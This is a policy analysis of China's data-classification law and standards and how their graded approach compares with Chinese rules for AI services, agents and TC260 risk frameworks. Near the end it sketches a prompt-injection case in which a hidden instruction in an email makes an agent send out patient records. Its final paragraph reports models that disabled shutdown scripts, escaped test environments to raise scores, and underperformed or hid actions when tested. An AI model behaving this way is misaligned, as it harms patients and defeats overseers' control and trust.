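# China's graded data protection as a template for tiered AI supervision

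## How does the Data Security Law grade data, and what follows from a grade?

China's Data Security Law, the country's general statute on data protection, took effect on 1 September 2021. It uses a practice that Chinese officials call classification and grading (分类分级). Officials and companies first sort data by type, then rank them by importance and by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing them would cause. Higher-ranked data carry stricter legal duties. The same phrase now appears in Chinese rules on artificial intelligence, including the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures). It also appears in AI risk guidance from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and in AI laws drafted by academics. The shared wording does not prove that the data law was the model, since China graded computer networks before it graded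 data, and the European Union's AI Act also has tiers.

In DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), "data" means any record of information, electronic or not, and "handling" covers activities from collection and storage to transfer and disclosure. The law also applies to conduct abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

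Several agencies enforce the law. Ministries for industry, telecommunications, transport, finance, health and other fields supervise data in their own sectors, and the police and state-security organs act within their remits. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, coordinates the supervision of network data. A central national security body above these agencies sets strategy and runs a "coordination mechanism" among the departments.

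### The older scheme for networks

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law made compulsory, sorts computer networks into five security levels. According to the law firm Covington (2021), a network's level depends on how severely damage to it, or an attack on it, would affect national security, social order and economic interests. The level applies to the whole network, so a harmless spreadsheet has the same level as a sensitive database on the same network.

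The Data Security Law kept the Multi-Level Protection Scheme as a minimum. Article 27 requires anyone who handles data over a network to build on the scheme when meeting the law's security duties. A 2021 draft of the implementing regulations, translated by AppInChina, would have required any system with important data to meet Level 3 or above "in principle". The corresponding article of the final regulations keeps the scheme as a base but does not specify a level.

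Tang and Wu (2026), in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, argue that the Data Security Law combined the idea of grading from the Cybersecurity Law with the idea of classification from the Personal Information Protection Law, which singles out sensitive personal information. The origin they give for classification is doubtful, since legislators passed the Personal Information Protection Law two months after the Data Security Law. Their account of grading is more convincing, because Chinese security law was already ranking things by the harm a breach would cause. This earlier ranking weakens any argument that a later rule with grades must derive from the Data Security Law.

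### Article 21: two tests and two special classes

Article 21 grades data by their importance to economic and social development and by the harm to national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of individuals and organisations if they were altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. The article gives no formula for combining these two tests and no full list of grades, but it names two special classes, important data and core data. "General data", the usual term for the remainder, comes from a later national standard.

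The law relies on catalogues to identify important data and does not define the term itself. The national coordination mechanism brings departments together to write the national catalogues. Each region and ministry then determines a specific catalogue for its own territory or sector and gives the listed data special protection.

The law defines core data by subject, as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Article 21 provides for "a stricter management system" for these data but does not assign anyone to list them. Legislators added the class only in the final text, and Covington remarked at the time that a company had no clear way to determine whether it held such data or how to protect them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations under the law in 2024, but they did not fill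 this gap. They leave core data to separate national rules, according to *Network Data Security Management Regulation*, a page by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners.

### What a grade costs

Article 27 requires everyone who handles data, whatever its grade, to run a security management system that covers every stage of their work, train their staff and take technical precautions. Article 29 also requires them to monitor risks and report incidents.

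A company with important data must also name the people and the management body responsible for data security. Under Article 30, it must assess its risks periodically and send the supervising department a report on the types and amounts of important data it handles, what it does with them, the risks and its countermeasures. Article 31 limits exports of important data. Operators of critical information infrastructure follow the Cybersecurity Law, which requires them to store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Other companies follow rules that the CAC writes with other departments.

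Fines rise less steadily than duties from one grade to the next. Under Article 45, a company that fails to meet its duties under Articles 27, 29 or 30 faces a correction order, a warning and possibly a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If it refuses to make corrections, or if the failure has serious consequences such as a large leak, the fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan and the authorities can revoke its licence. These figures are the same for general and important data, so a company holding important data has more duties but faces the same range of fines for breaching each one.

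Penalties are heavier for core data. A violation of the core-data rules that endangers sovereignty, security or development interests carries a fine of 2 to 10 million yuan, with criminal liability if the conduct amounts to a crime. For illegal export of important data, Article 46 sets an ordinary fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and Covington gives a maximum of 10 million yuan for serious cases, the same maximum as for core data.

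### The national standard's table of harms

A company applying Article 21 has to tell serious harm from slight harm. The main guidance is GB/T 43697-2024, a national standard on data classification and grading. According to Linklaters' *China* (2024), TC260 released the standard on 15 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 October.

A company first sorts its data by industry (finance, telecommunications, health and so on), then by business attributes such as the department responsible or what the data describe. Next it looks at features that affect the grade, including the group or region the data cover and their precision, scale and coverage. It then considers who would be harmed, and how badly, if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused the data. A table combines these two answers into a grade. KPMG's *Focus on data security governance in financial industry* (2024) and Tang and Wu both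 reproduce the table.

| Who or what suffers | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

The bottom row matters most for an ordinary business. Harm to a person or company alone, however grave, never raises data above the general grade. The standard partly accounts for such harm by splitting general data into four levels. Level 1 covers data whose compromise would harm nobody. Levels 2 and 3 cover general and serious harm to individuals or organisations, respectively. Level 4 covers especially serious harm to them, or general harm to the economy, social order or the public interest.

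When a data set contains data of different grades, the highest grade applies. Tang and Wu give the example of a company that cannot tell whether its data are core or important, and must treat them as core.

The standard also changes the definition of core data. The statute defines them by subject, but the standard's table defines them by how severe the harm would be if they were compromised, which a company can at least try to assess. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and Tang and Wu point out that departing from a standard does not necessarily breach a legal duty. The standard still matters in practice because regulators rely on it. When the CAC answered questions about data exports in April 2025, it directed companies to this standard to identify important data, according to SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China’s Data Export Security Management Policies* (2025).

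### An illustration: a hospital's image archive

For example, a regional hospital might keep the scans of 400,000 patients, filed with their diagnoses, and a foreign company might want a copy to train a diagnostic model.

The archive is easy to sort as both health-care data and sensitive personal information. Its grade depends on how much of it is being graded. If one patient's scans leak, the patient may suffer badly, but the harm stays in the bottom row of the table, so the scans are general data, perhaps at Level 3. A leak of the whole archive could affect public health or the public interest, so the archive as a whole may warrant a higher grade.

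The table doesn't set the number of people at which this happens, but some local rules do. The Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, trial rules of 2024 for data exports from the city's free-trade zone, treat ordinary personal information as important data above 10 million people and sensitive personal information at 1 million. The threshold drops to 100,000 where the records include bank accounts, insurance accounts or medical treatment. The archive covers four times that number, so it would count as important data under these rules.

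The Beijing figures apply only to organisations registered in the zone, and criteria from the sector's own regulator take priority over them. A hospital in Guangdong would look first to 全国团体标准信息平台's *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南* (2024), a guide to identifying important data in health care. The guide also cites national rules from 2022 under which medical institutions must give priority to important data and to networks at Level 3 and above. The hospital therefore has to manage two grades, one for its network and one for its data.

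If the hospital declares the archive and the health authority confirms it as important, the hospital must name a responsible officer and report on the archive's risks. The copy for the foreign company cannot leave China until the CAC has assessed the export. If no authority has published criteria or replied, the hospital is in the position many companies complained about for years.

### Slow catalogues, and the replies to the complaint

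The catalogues were slow to appear. According to CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024), a Japanese account of the standards work, drafters began a separate national standard on identifying important data in April 2021 and published drafts for comment in 2022, but never issued it. Its content became an annex to GB/T 43697-2024. In *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'*, Livingston and Nunlist counted only two sector regulators, those for industry and for natural resources, that had issued measures on grading and the duties attached to it by April 2024. A year later, Shanghai was still preparing its rules for managing catalogues, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

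Companies meanwhile risked penalties for exporting data that they had not been told was important. South China Morning Post's *China's data regulations need more 'clarity', EU companies say in survey* reports that 81 per cent of companies in a poll by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China wanted clarification of what counts as important data, compared with 59 per cent for "personal information".

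The CAC responded in March 2024 with new rules on cross-border data, available in English in Hao (2024), *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. Article 2 requires companies to identify and declare important data under the relevant provisions. However, they do not have to seek an export assessment for important data unless a department or region has notified them, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

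Many companies took this as permission to wait. Livingston and Nunlist call that a misreading, because a company must work out with its regulator which of its data are important before the question of exporting them arises. They cite an official in Tianjin who told companies to be "proactive".

A second set of CAC answers, from May 2025, settled much of the dispute. According to China Briefing's summary, *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025), a company does not break the rules by failing to report important data if its sector has no published criteria and no authority has notified it. Once an authority confirms the data as important, a company that wants to keep exporting them has two months to apply for an assessment. Companies in sectors without criteria can therefore safely wait, but Livingston and Nunlist are right about sectors with criteria, which by then included industry,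 telecommunications, natural resources and statistics. But some departments pass on their criteria in meetings or internal documents, so a newcomer to the sector may never see them.

The March 2024 rules also let free-trade zones write "negative lists". Data outside a zone's list can leave the country without an assessment, a standard contract or certification. Some entries are more specific than others. For the car industry, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025) includes traffic-flow and logistics data that reflect how the economy is doing, and street video that shows faces and number plates. A list for the credit-reporting industry from the Ministry of Commerce (2025) gives a circular definition of important data, as whatever the sector's regulator has determined to be important.

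The Beijing rules of 2024 also classify AI training data, algorithm source code and control programs as important data where they could affect national security or the public interest. Livingston and Nunlist found similar items in a draft standard from the industry ministry. Parts of an AI system can therefore already be graded as data, regardless of what the system does.

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, translated in Sabio (2024), *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, have been in force since 1 January 2025. Under Article 29, companies must identify and declare important data, and the authorities must promptly tell them which data they have confirmed as important, or announce this publicly. The officer responsible for data security must belong to the company's management team and may report directly to the regulator. The Data Security Law requires "periodic"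 risk assessments, which the regulations make annual. A company must also carry out a further assessment before it shares important data or gives it to a contractor. Some of these duties also apply to any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, whether or not a catalogue lists the data.

Companies can still export data graded important if the CAC approves it. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 export assessments, according to SESEC, and 44 involved important data. Seven of the 44 failed. The applications covered 509 items of important data, of which the CAC cleared 325, or about 64 per cent. These figures cover only companies that applied, not those that held back or never realised they should apply.

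### The catalogues in 2026

Five years after the law took effect, the catalogues are still incomplete. The most detailed recent addition is a guide for financial information services, such as market-data terminals and research platforms, which six agencies published on 13 June 2026. *从原则到细则* (段, 权 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that the guide uses the national standard's harm table but splits general data into "sensitive" and "routine", which makes four grades in all.

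Under the guide, a data set on individual users also becomes important at 10 million people for basic details, 1 million for transactions and 100,000 for biometric data. An earlier draft would have automatically made the largest sets core data, such as the basic details of 100 million users, but the agencies dropped that rule. The guide does not grade other data by size. Commodity data, industry indicators and research reports can be important if they are more precise or complete than anything the government has published and describe a province or more.

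Other sectors lag behind. The Pingdingshan Agriculture and Rural Affairs Bureau, a city office in Henan province, was circulating a draft of the agriculture guide in mid-2026. Even in finance, the work of declaring and confirming important data is still under way, according to 段 and colleagues.

Duties and enforcement have moved faster than the lists. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued detailed measures on risk assessment, in force since 20 August 2026. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China, along with two other departments, jointly announce* (2026) reports that the measures repeat the yearly requirement for important data and add a new assessment after any major change that could harm security. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda, see regulators paying more attention to illegal exports of important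 data. American companies have noticed little relief. The US-China Business Council's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) heads its findings on the subject "Cross-border data rules stabilize, not improve".

The finance guide also does not prescribe security measures for each grade, as 段 and colleagues point out. It explains how a company should grade its data and requires the company to report its important data, and to report again if the number of entries or the volume changes by 30 per cent. But each company has to work out, within the general law, what encryption, access limits and approvals a grade calls for.

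## Which Chinese AI rules call for graded supervision, and what do they require?

China's rules on AI services have referred to classification and grading since 2022. The first rules to do so call for grades but don't name any, unlike the finance guide, which companies can use to find the grade of their data.

### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms choose what a person sees in a video feed or search results, or which driver gets an order. The CAC and three other agencies issued rules for them that took effect on 1 March 2022. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Translation*, the rules also cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so they applied to some generative AI before the Generative AI Measures existed.

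Article 23 tells the regulators to set up a graded system for algorithm security and to manage providers according to:

- the service's "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability"
- the categories of content
- the number of users
- the importance of the data that the algorithm handles
- how far the service interferes in what users do

The list is open-ended, and the article does not weight the criteria or fix a number of grades. The importance of the data is the criterion closest to the Data Security Law. A regulator could use it to base an algorithm's grade on the grade of its data, for instance by placing any service that handles important data in a higher class. But the rules do not require this or mention the catalogues of important data.

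Only the first criterion triggers filing and a security assessment. A provider whose service meets it must file within 10 working days of launch, giving the regulator the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. A provider that fails to file and then refuses to do so when told to correct this faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Most of the other duties, such as letting users switch off personalised recommendations, do not depend on grade.

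The trigger, usually translated as "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", comes from 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services. Those rules cover forums, chat groups, live streaming and other services through which people can air opinions or organise others to act. The test therefore concerns influence on the public, so a service with a small, closed group of users could fall outside it even if it handled very sensitive data.

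### How grading entered the Generative AI Measures

The CAC published a draft of the Generative AI Measures in April 2023. The translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not mention graded supervision (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023). The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text in July, and AGORA's version mentions it in two places (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

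Article 3 commits the state to "tolerant and cautious graded management by category" of generative AI services. Under Article 16, the regulators of each field are to write "rules or guidelines" for supervision by type and grade. The article sets no deadline. It also gives the regulators no common scale, so the education ministry could grade tutoring programs by one test while the broadcasting regulator graded video generators by another.

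The agencies made several other changes between the two texts.

| | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as public services | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
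| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make the data truer and more accurate |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent and the breach is grave or uncorrected | No fine of their own |
| Graded supervision | Absent | Articles 3 and 16 |

The same revision that relaxed the rules also introduced grading. The Data Security Law adds duties to a common minimum, whereas the Measures started from strict duties for every public service and then limited the heaviest duties to some services. The words "tolerant and cautious" suggest that the drafters promised grading partly to reassure the industry.

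Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In a 2023 analysis, 段 and colleagues wrote that this greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

### Two tiers in practice

The main division is in Article 17, which requires providers of services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Providers of other services offered to the public are exempt from both duties but must still follow the rest of the Measures, which require them to use lawfully sourced training data, label generated images and video, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content.

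For example, an insurer might train a language model and release it as a chatbot that anyone in China can ask about health, money or the news. The chatbot can shape what many people believe, so the insurer would have to assess and file it. The insurer's staff might also use the same model to summarise claims and suggest which ones to refuse. If the public has no access to that tool, the Measures do not apply to it. A refused claim may harm a customer far more than a chatbot's answer would, but that possible harm does not affect the tier.

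The data laws still apply to the insurer's claims records, so the insurer may have the extra duties for important data even though the internal tool needs no filing.

Filing is now more complex than Article 17 suggests. A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes separate procedures for algorithms and large models. For an algorithm, a company submits a signed commitment, an account of how it meets its security responsibilities, a self-assessment and the information it will make public. An application to file a model goes first to the provincial internet office and then to the national CAC.

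A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, which the local internet office handles. The choice between filing and registration depends on where the model comes from, regardless of how much harm the application could do. If both services met the Article 17 trigger, a legal-advice app that calls a filed model would normally register, while a company that trained its own model to write poems for the public would have to file.

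By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose by about two-thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. The administration's notice distinguishes some services by product type, such as on-device services for phones, but does not give any of them a risk grade.

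### Did the AI rules borrow from the data law?

Timing is the first evidence that the algorithm rules borrowed from the Data Security Law. The CAC released the draft rules on 27 August 2021, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), five days before the law took effect. The final rules cite the law as part of their legal basis, so the officials who wrote them clearly knew it. The rules also make the importance of data a grading criterion, which is the best textual evidence that the law influenced them.

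The Generative AI Measures also cite the Data Security Law, but only after the Cybersecurity Law, which is the basis of the older grading scheme for networks. The citation is weak evidence that graded supervision came from the Data Security Law, because the April draft cited that law too and contained no graded supervision.

The shared phrase is also weak evidence, because the Measures use it for two different purposes without connecting them. Article 6 calls for opening public data "by type and grade", which is data grading in the ordinary sense, while Articles 3 and 16 apply the phrase to the supervision of AI services. Training a service on important data does not move it into the filing tier, although Article 7 requires the provider to obey the Data Security Law when handling training data.

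The two schemes are somewhat alike in that both leave much of the grading to sector regulators. But the Measures have no catalogues or named grades comparable to those for important and core data, and they do not rank services by the severity of possible harm. Public access is also decisive under the Measures, whereas important data remain important even if no outsider can access them.

The Measures clearly borrow their procedures and trigger from the regulation of online content. Article 17 refers to the 2022 algorithm rules for the filing procedure, and the April draft also cited the 2018 rules on security assessments, whose title contains the trigger phrase. That phrase is three years older than the Data Security Law. Showing that the drafters took the idea of grading from that law would require similar evidence, such as a cross-reference to its grades or an official explanation naming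 it as the model. The algorithm rules and the Measures contain neither.

### The Cybersecurity Law's AI article

Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with AI. Under the article's first paragraph, the state supports AI research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a newspaper article by the law professor Zou Xuegeng that quotes this paragraph.

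Zou regards the amendment as writing into statute the governance experience gained under earlier regulations, including the Generative AI Measures. This fairly describes the balance between development and security, which appears in both texts, but the amendment's paragraph omits grading. It also describes what the state will do and gives companies no specific duty, so it leaves the two tiers of the Measures unchanged.

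### The 2026 Opinions on AI agents

AI agents can plan and carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, by using other software. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs translates in full in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Opinions sort what agents do in two separate ways.

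Item 6 sorts decisions into those only the user may take, those that require the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself. Even when the agent decides by itself, the user keeps the right to know about the decision and the final say over it. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these groups, and Geopolitechs asks where a company should place actions such as deleting files, emailing customers or approving loans.

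Item 11 calls for governance graded by an agent's "application scenarios and potential impacts". In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

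The Opinions come closer to the Data Security Law than the Generative AI Measures do, because they take account of the effects of a failure. An agent that helps a hospital diagnose patients could receive close supervision even if only doctors used it. But the Opinions do not define a sensitive sector or provide a scale of harm, and many uses, such as tutoring or customer service, do not clearly fit either description. The EU AI Act also sorts AI by its use, so the resemblance to the Data Security Law does not show where the approach came from.

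The Opinions do not bind companies as a law or the Generative AI Measures do. They implement "AI+", a State Council policy on spreading AI through the economy, and contain no penalties. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as "implementation guidelines". Item 11 ties filing, testing and recalls to existing laws, regulations and standards. A regulator would therefore need a legal basis elsewhere to punish a company for skipping a test. The Opinions can still matter to a company because they set goals for the officials who supervise it.

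Local governments had not set the grades by the autumn. In its measures on AI agents, Beijing promises only to "explore" a graded system of supervision, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

According to Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, the national plan for digital development up to 2030 calls for improving the filing of generative AI and setting up risk assessments for AI in key fields. It also calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and services that imitate human companions. Most of this extends the existing procedure to new types of product without adding levels to it. Zhao argues that agents bring new kinds of security risk as well as greater ones, because an agent can search for weaknesses and write fraudulent emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour. If so, regulators have good reason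 to sort agents by type, but they would still need a way to tell a dangerous agent from a harmless one of the same type.

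## How does China's standards committee grade AI risk?

TC260, the committee that wrote the data-grading standard, has made the most developed Chinese attempt to distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI. Under the CAC's guidance, it has published three yearly versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework and a draft national standard for grading AI applications. These documents don't bind companies, but they contain a common scale of risk, which the Generative AI Measures and the Opinions on agents lack.

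### Version 1.0: categories without levels

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into two groups. Inherent risks, such as opaque algorithms, poisoned training data and flawed software, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use it, and the Framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. For example, a wrong decision by a diagnostic system is a real-world risk, while a personalised feed that narrows what someone reads is a cognitive one.

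The document matches these risks with technical remedies but does not rank them. Its governance chapter recommends grading only in general terms, saying that regulators should classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and build a testing system around levels of risk. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that this version included only the concept of grading.

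The same chapter recommends registering an AI system if its computing and reasoning capacity reaches a certain threshold, or if people use it in specific industries and fields. It also recommends safety protection for registered systems at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 did not set the threshold or name the industries. Both triggers differ from the one in the Generative AI Measures, which depends on a service's influence over the public. A very capable model used only in a company's own laboratory would not require filing under the Measures but could reach a capacity threshold.

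TC260 says it wrote version 1.0 of the Framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic statement of October 2023, rather than the Data Security Law. *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (郭秀晶 and 冯洪荣, 2026) quotes the passage of the Initiative that calls for testing by risk level and for "classified and graded" management. The data law could still have influenced the Initiative, which came two years later. But version 1.0 mentions important data only in instructions to developers to follow data-security rules in training and to protect such data in a system's outputs, and it does not use the grade of the data to grade the AI.

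### A scale in version 2.0, agents in version 3.0

TC260 added a scale in version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC, it grades risk by three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what people use the system
- the system's level of intelligence
- the scale of its use

The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system can rate high on one factor and lower on another. A simple chatbot with 200 million users has a large scale but modest intelligence, while an agent that runs a single power station has a small scale but greater intelligence.

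In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it. The official announcement was also cautious. According to MLex's summary, version 2.0 only "explores" risk grading. This left the sectors with much to do. Ten months later, 郭秀晶 and 冯洪荣 still listed missing standards and a lack of supervision among the problems of managing AI in education.

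Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the same three factors. Its second principle is to grade risk by scenario, intelligence and scale, and to match the response to the grade. State television also stressed matching measures to risk levels, in a report 央广网 carried as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

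The list of risks changed more than the grading factors did. AI agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, now have their own headings. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change by saying that what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world. Version 3.0's appendix on managing the risks of agents is about three times as long as its appendix on grading principles.

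### The draft standard of July 2026

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scale into a formal standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. It published the draft on 15 July 2026, two months before version 3.0. According to China Briefing, the draft gives developers and operators a method for grading the security of their own AI applications.

They first classify the application by scenario, task and intelligence capability. The scenario is the sector and setting, such as finance or health care. The task may be generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. Intelligence capability is how capable and autonomous the system is. The Framework uses scale instead of task. The number of users could still affect the result here, because a fault that reaches more people does more harm.

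Developers and operators then consider how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The risk levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. If parts of the assessment lead to different levels, the strictest applies.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. The year is probably a mistake, because the usual 60-day comment period for a Chinese national standard would have ended on 13 September 2026.

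*推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) describes a second scale, set out in the industry standard YD/T 7173-2026. The industry ministry approved the standard in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 November. It grades AI risks as low, medium, high or severe. For example, a small financial loss for one organisation is a low risk, while a shutdown of its key business is a severe one. A company that followed both documents would have to report the same fault on two scales.

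### A worked example: software that reads chest scans

The numbers and levels in this example are invented. The hospital with the archive of patient scans now uses an AI system to look for lung cancer. The scenario is health care, and the task is decision support because a radiologist also reads every scan. The system is good at finding tumours but can do nothing else, so its intelligence capability is limited.

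The hospital reads 40,000 chest scans a year, of which 400 show cancer. The system misses 20 of these, and the radiologists catch 16 of the 20. Four patients a year therefore go home with a cancer that nobody has noticed. The hospital might grade its risks like this:

| Risk | Domain | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters scans or results | Cyber systems | Low | High | General |
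| Patients' scans leak | Information | Low | High | General |
| A missed tumour delays treatment | Physical world | Medium | High | Relatively serious |
| Radiologists come to rely on the system and check less | Cognition and derivative risks | Medium | Medium | General |
| The system makes more errors for groups with few scans in the training data | Ethics | Medium | Medium | General |

The strictest level prevails, so the application as a whole is "relatively serious".

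Now suppose the hospital saves money by letting the system issue reports without a radiologist. The software is the same, but its task has moved from decision support towards autonomous control, and missed cancers rise from 4 to 20. The hospital might raise the level to "major". Whatever the level, this use would also conflict with TC260's draft guide for AI in health care, which says that physicians must remain the decision-makers, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

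If the developer sells the system to 300 similar hospitals, and radiologists check every scan, there would be 1,200 missed cancers a year in total, or four at each hospital. Both developers and operators can use the draft's method, so they could justifiably assign different levels to the same product.

Whatever the answer, the application's level would be a third grade for the hospital to manage, alongside those for its network and its archive.

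### How the method differs from data grading

| | Data, under the national standard | AI applications, under the July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the grade | A data set | An application in a particular setting |
| Harms that count | Effects of leaking, altering, destroying or misusing the data | Effects in five domains, including physical injury, influence on thinking and ethical harm |
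| Likelihood | Not counted | Combined with severity |
| Levels | Core, important and general | Five, from low to extraordinarily major |
| Conflicting results | Highest grade applies | Strictest level applies |
| Who assigns the grade | The company proposes, and the authorities confirm important data | The developer or operator |
| Changes over time | New report when the data change substantially, in sectors such as finance | Repeated reassessment as the application changes |

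The largest difference is that the AI method takes into account how probable the harm is, whereas under the data standard a company assumes that a leak has happened and assesses only how bad it would be. Considering probability makes sense for a system that may work properly for years. But probability is hard to estimate for a new product with no accident record, and developers have a commercial reason to estimate low. An authority at least confirms which data sets are important. China Briefing describes no such check on an AI level, although it expects regulators and buyers to take an interest in companies' grading records.

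The AI draft also gives more weight to harm to individuals than the data grading system does, where such harm alone never raises data above the general grade. One of the draft's domains covers the physical world, so a missed tumour can determine the level of an AI system that reads scans. The industry standard goes further for companies, since damage to a single organisation can reach its top level.

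Reassessment matters more for AI than for data. An archive of scans stays much the same until somebody adds to it, but an AI application's risk level can change when the developer updates the model, the operator gives it new permissions, or staff stop checking its answers.

The draft has five levels, as does the Multi-Level Protection Scheme for networks, while the data law has three grades, but the draft and the network scheme share little else. The network scheme and the data standard both grade by the damage a failure would cause, without considering how likely the failure is. The draft combines probability with severity, which is ordinary risk assessment in engineering and insurance. Its level names may also come from China's Emergency Response Law, which sorts disasters and accidents into general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The draft uses the same four and adds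 "low" beneath them. The strictest-level rule is the closest match with the data standard, but it is weak evidence of borrowing because the network scheme also takes the higher of two results, one for a system's information and one for its services.

### General-purpose models and agents

The scan reader is easy to grade because it has one purpose. A general-purpose model may write birthday poems for one customer and approve payments for another. Two of the draft's three dimensions, scenario and task, therefore cannot be assessed until somebody deploys the model.

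The draft avoids much of this difficulty by grading applications rather than the underlying models. That works for a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, but less well for agents. Suppose the hospital buys a general agent that reads scans, books appointments and emails patients. If the hospital grades the agent as a whole, the strictest-level rule gives appointment booking the same level as diagnosis. If it grades each use separately, it can miss risks that arise from combining them. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to open patient records and send them out, even though the email tool and the records system each seemed safe alone.

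In version 3.0, TC260 lists agent risks that include excessive permissions, stolen credentials, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. Most of these depend on what the agent can access, and they could occur in a hospital, a bank or a travel agency. The scenario affects how much damage follows, but grading by scenario alone would miss the cause.

Another approach is to grade an agent's defences. In June 2026 Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a guide to assistant agents with levels from L1, basic protection, to L5, which requires defence in depth and auditing that can trace what happened. Buyers are supposed to choose a level that suits the risk of their own use. The guide grades the product's defences, so it doesn't need to assign the agent to a single scenario. The numbers could confuse buyers, though, because a high level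 means a well-protected agent in this guide but a dangerous application in TC260's draft.

Loss of control is harder to fit into a scale based on applications, because a developer could face it before a model has any customers. Version 3.0 places unexpected behaviour among the inherent risks of models. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of others that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. Some models deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done when they recognised a test.

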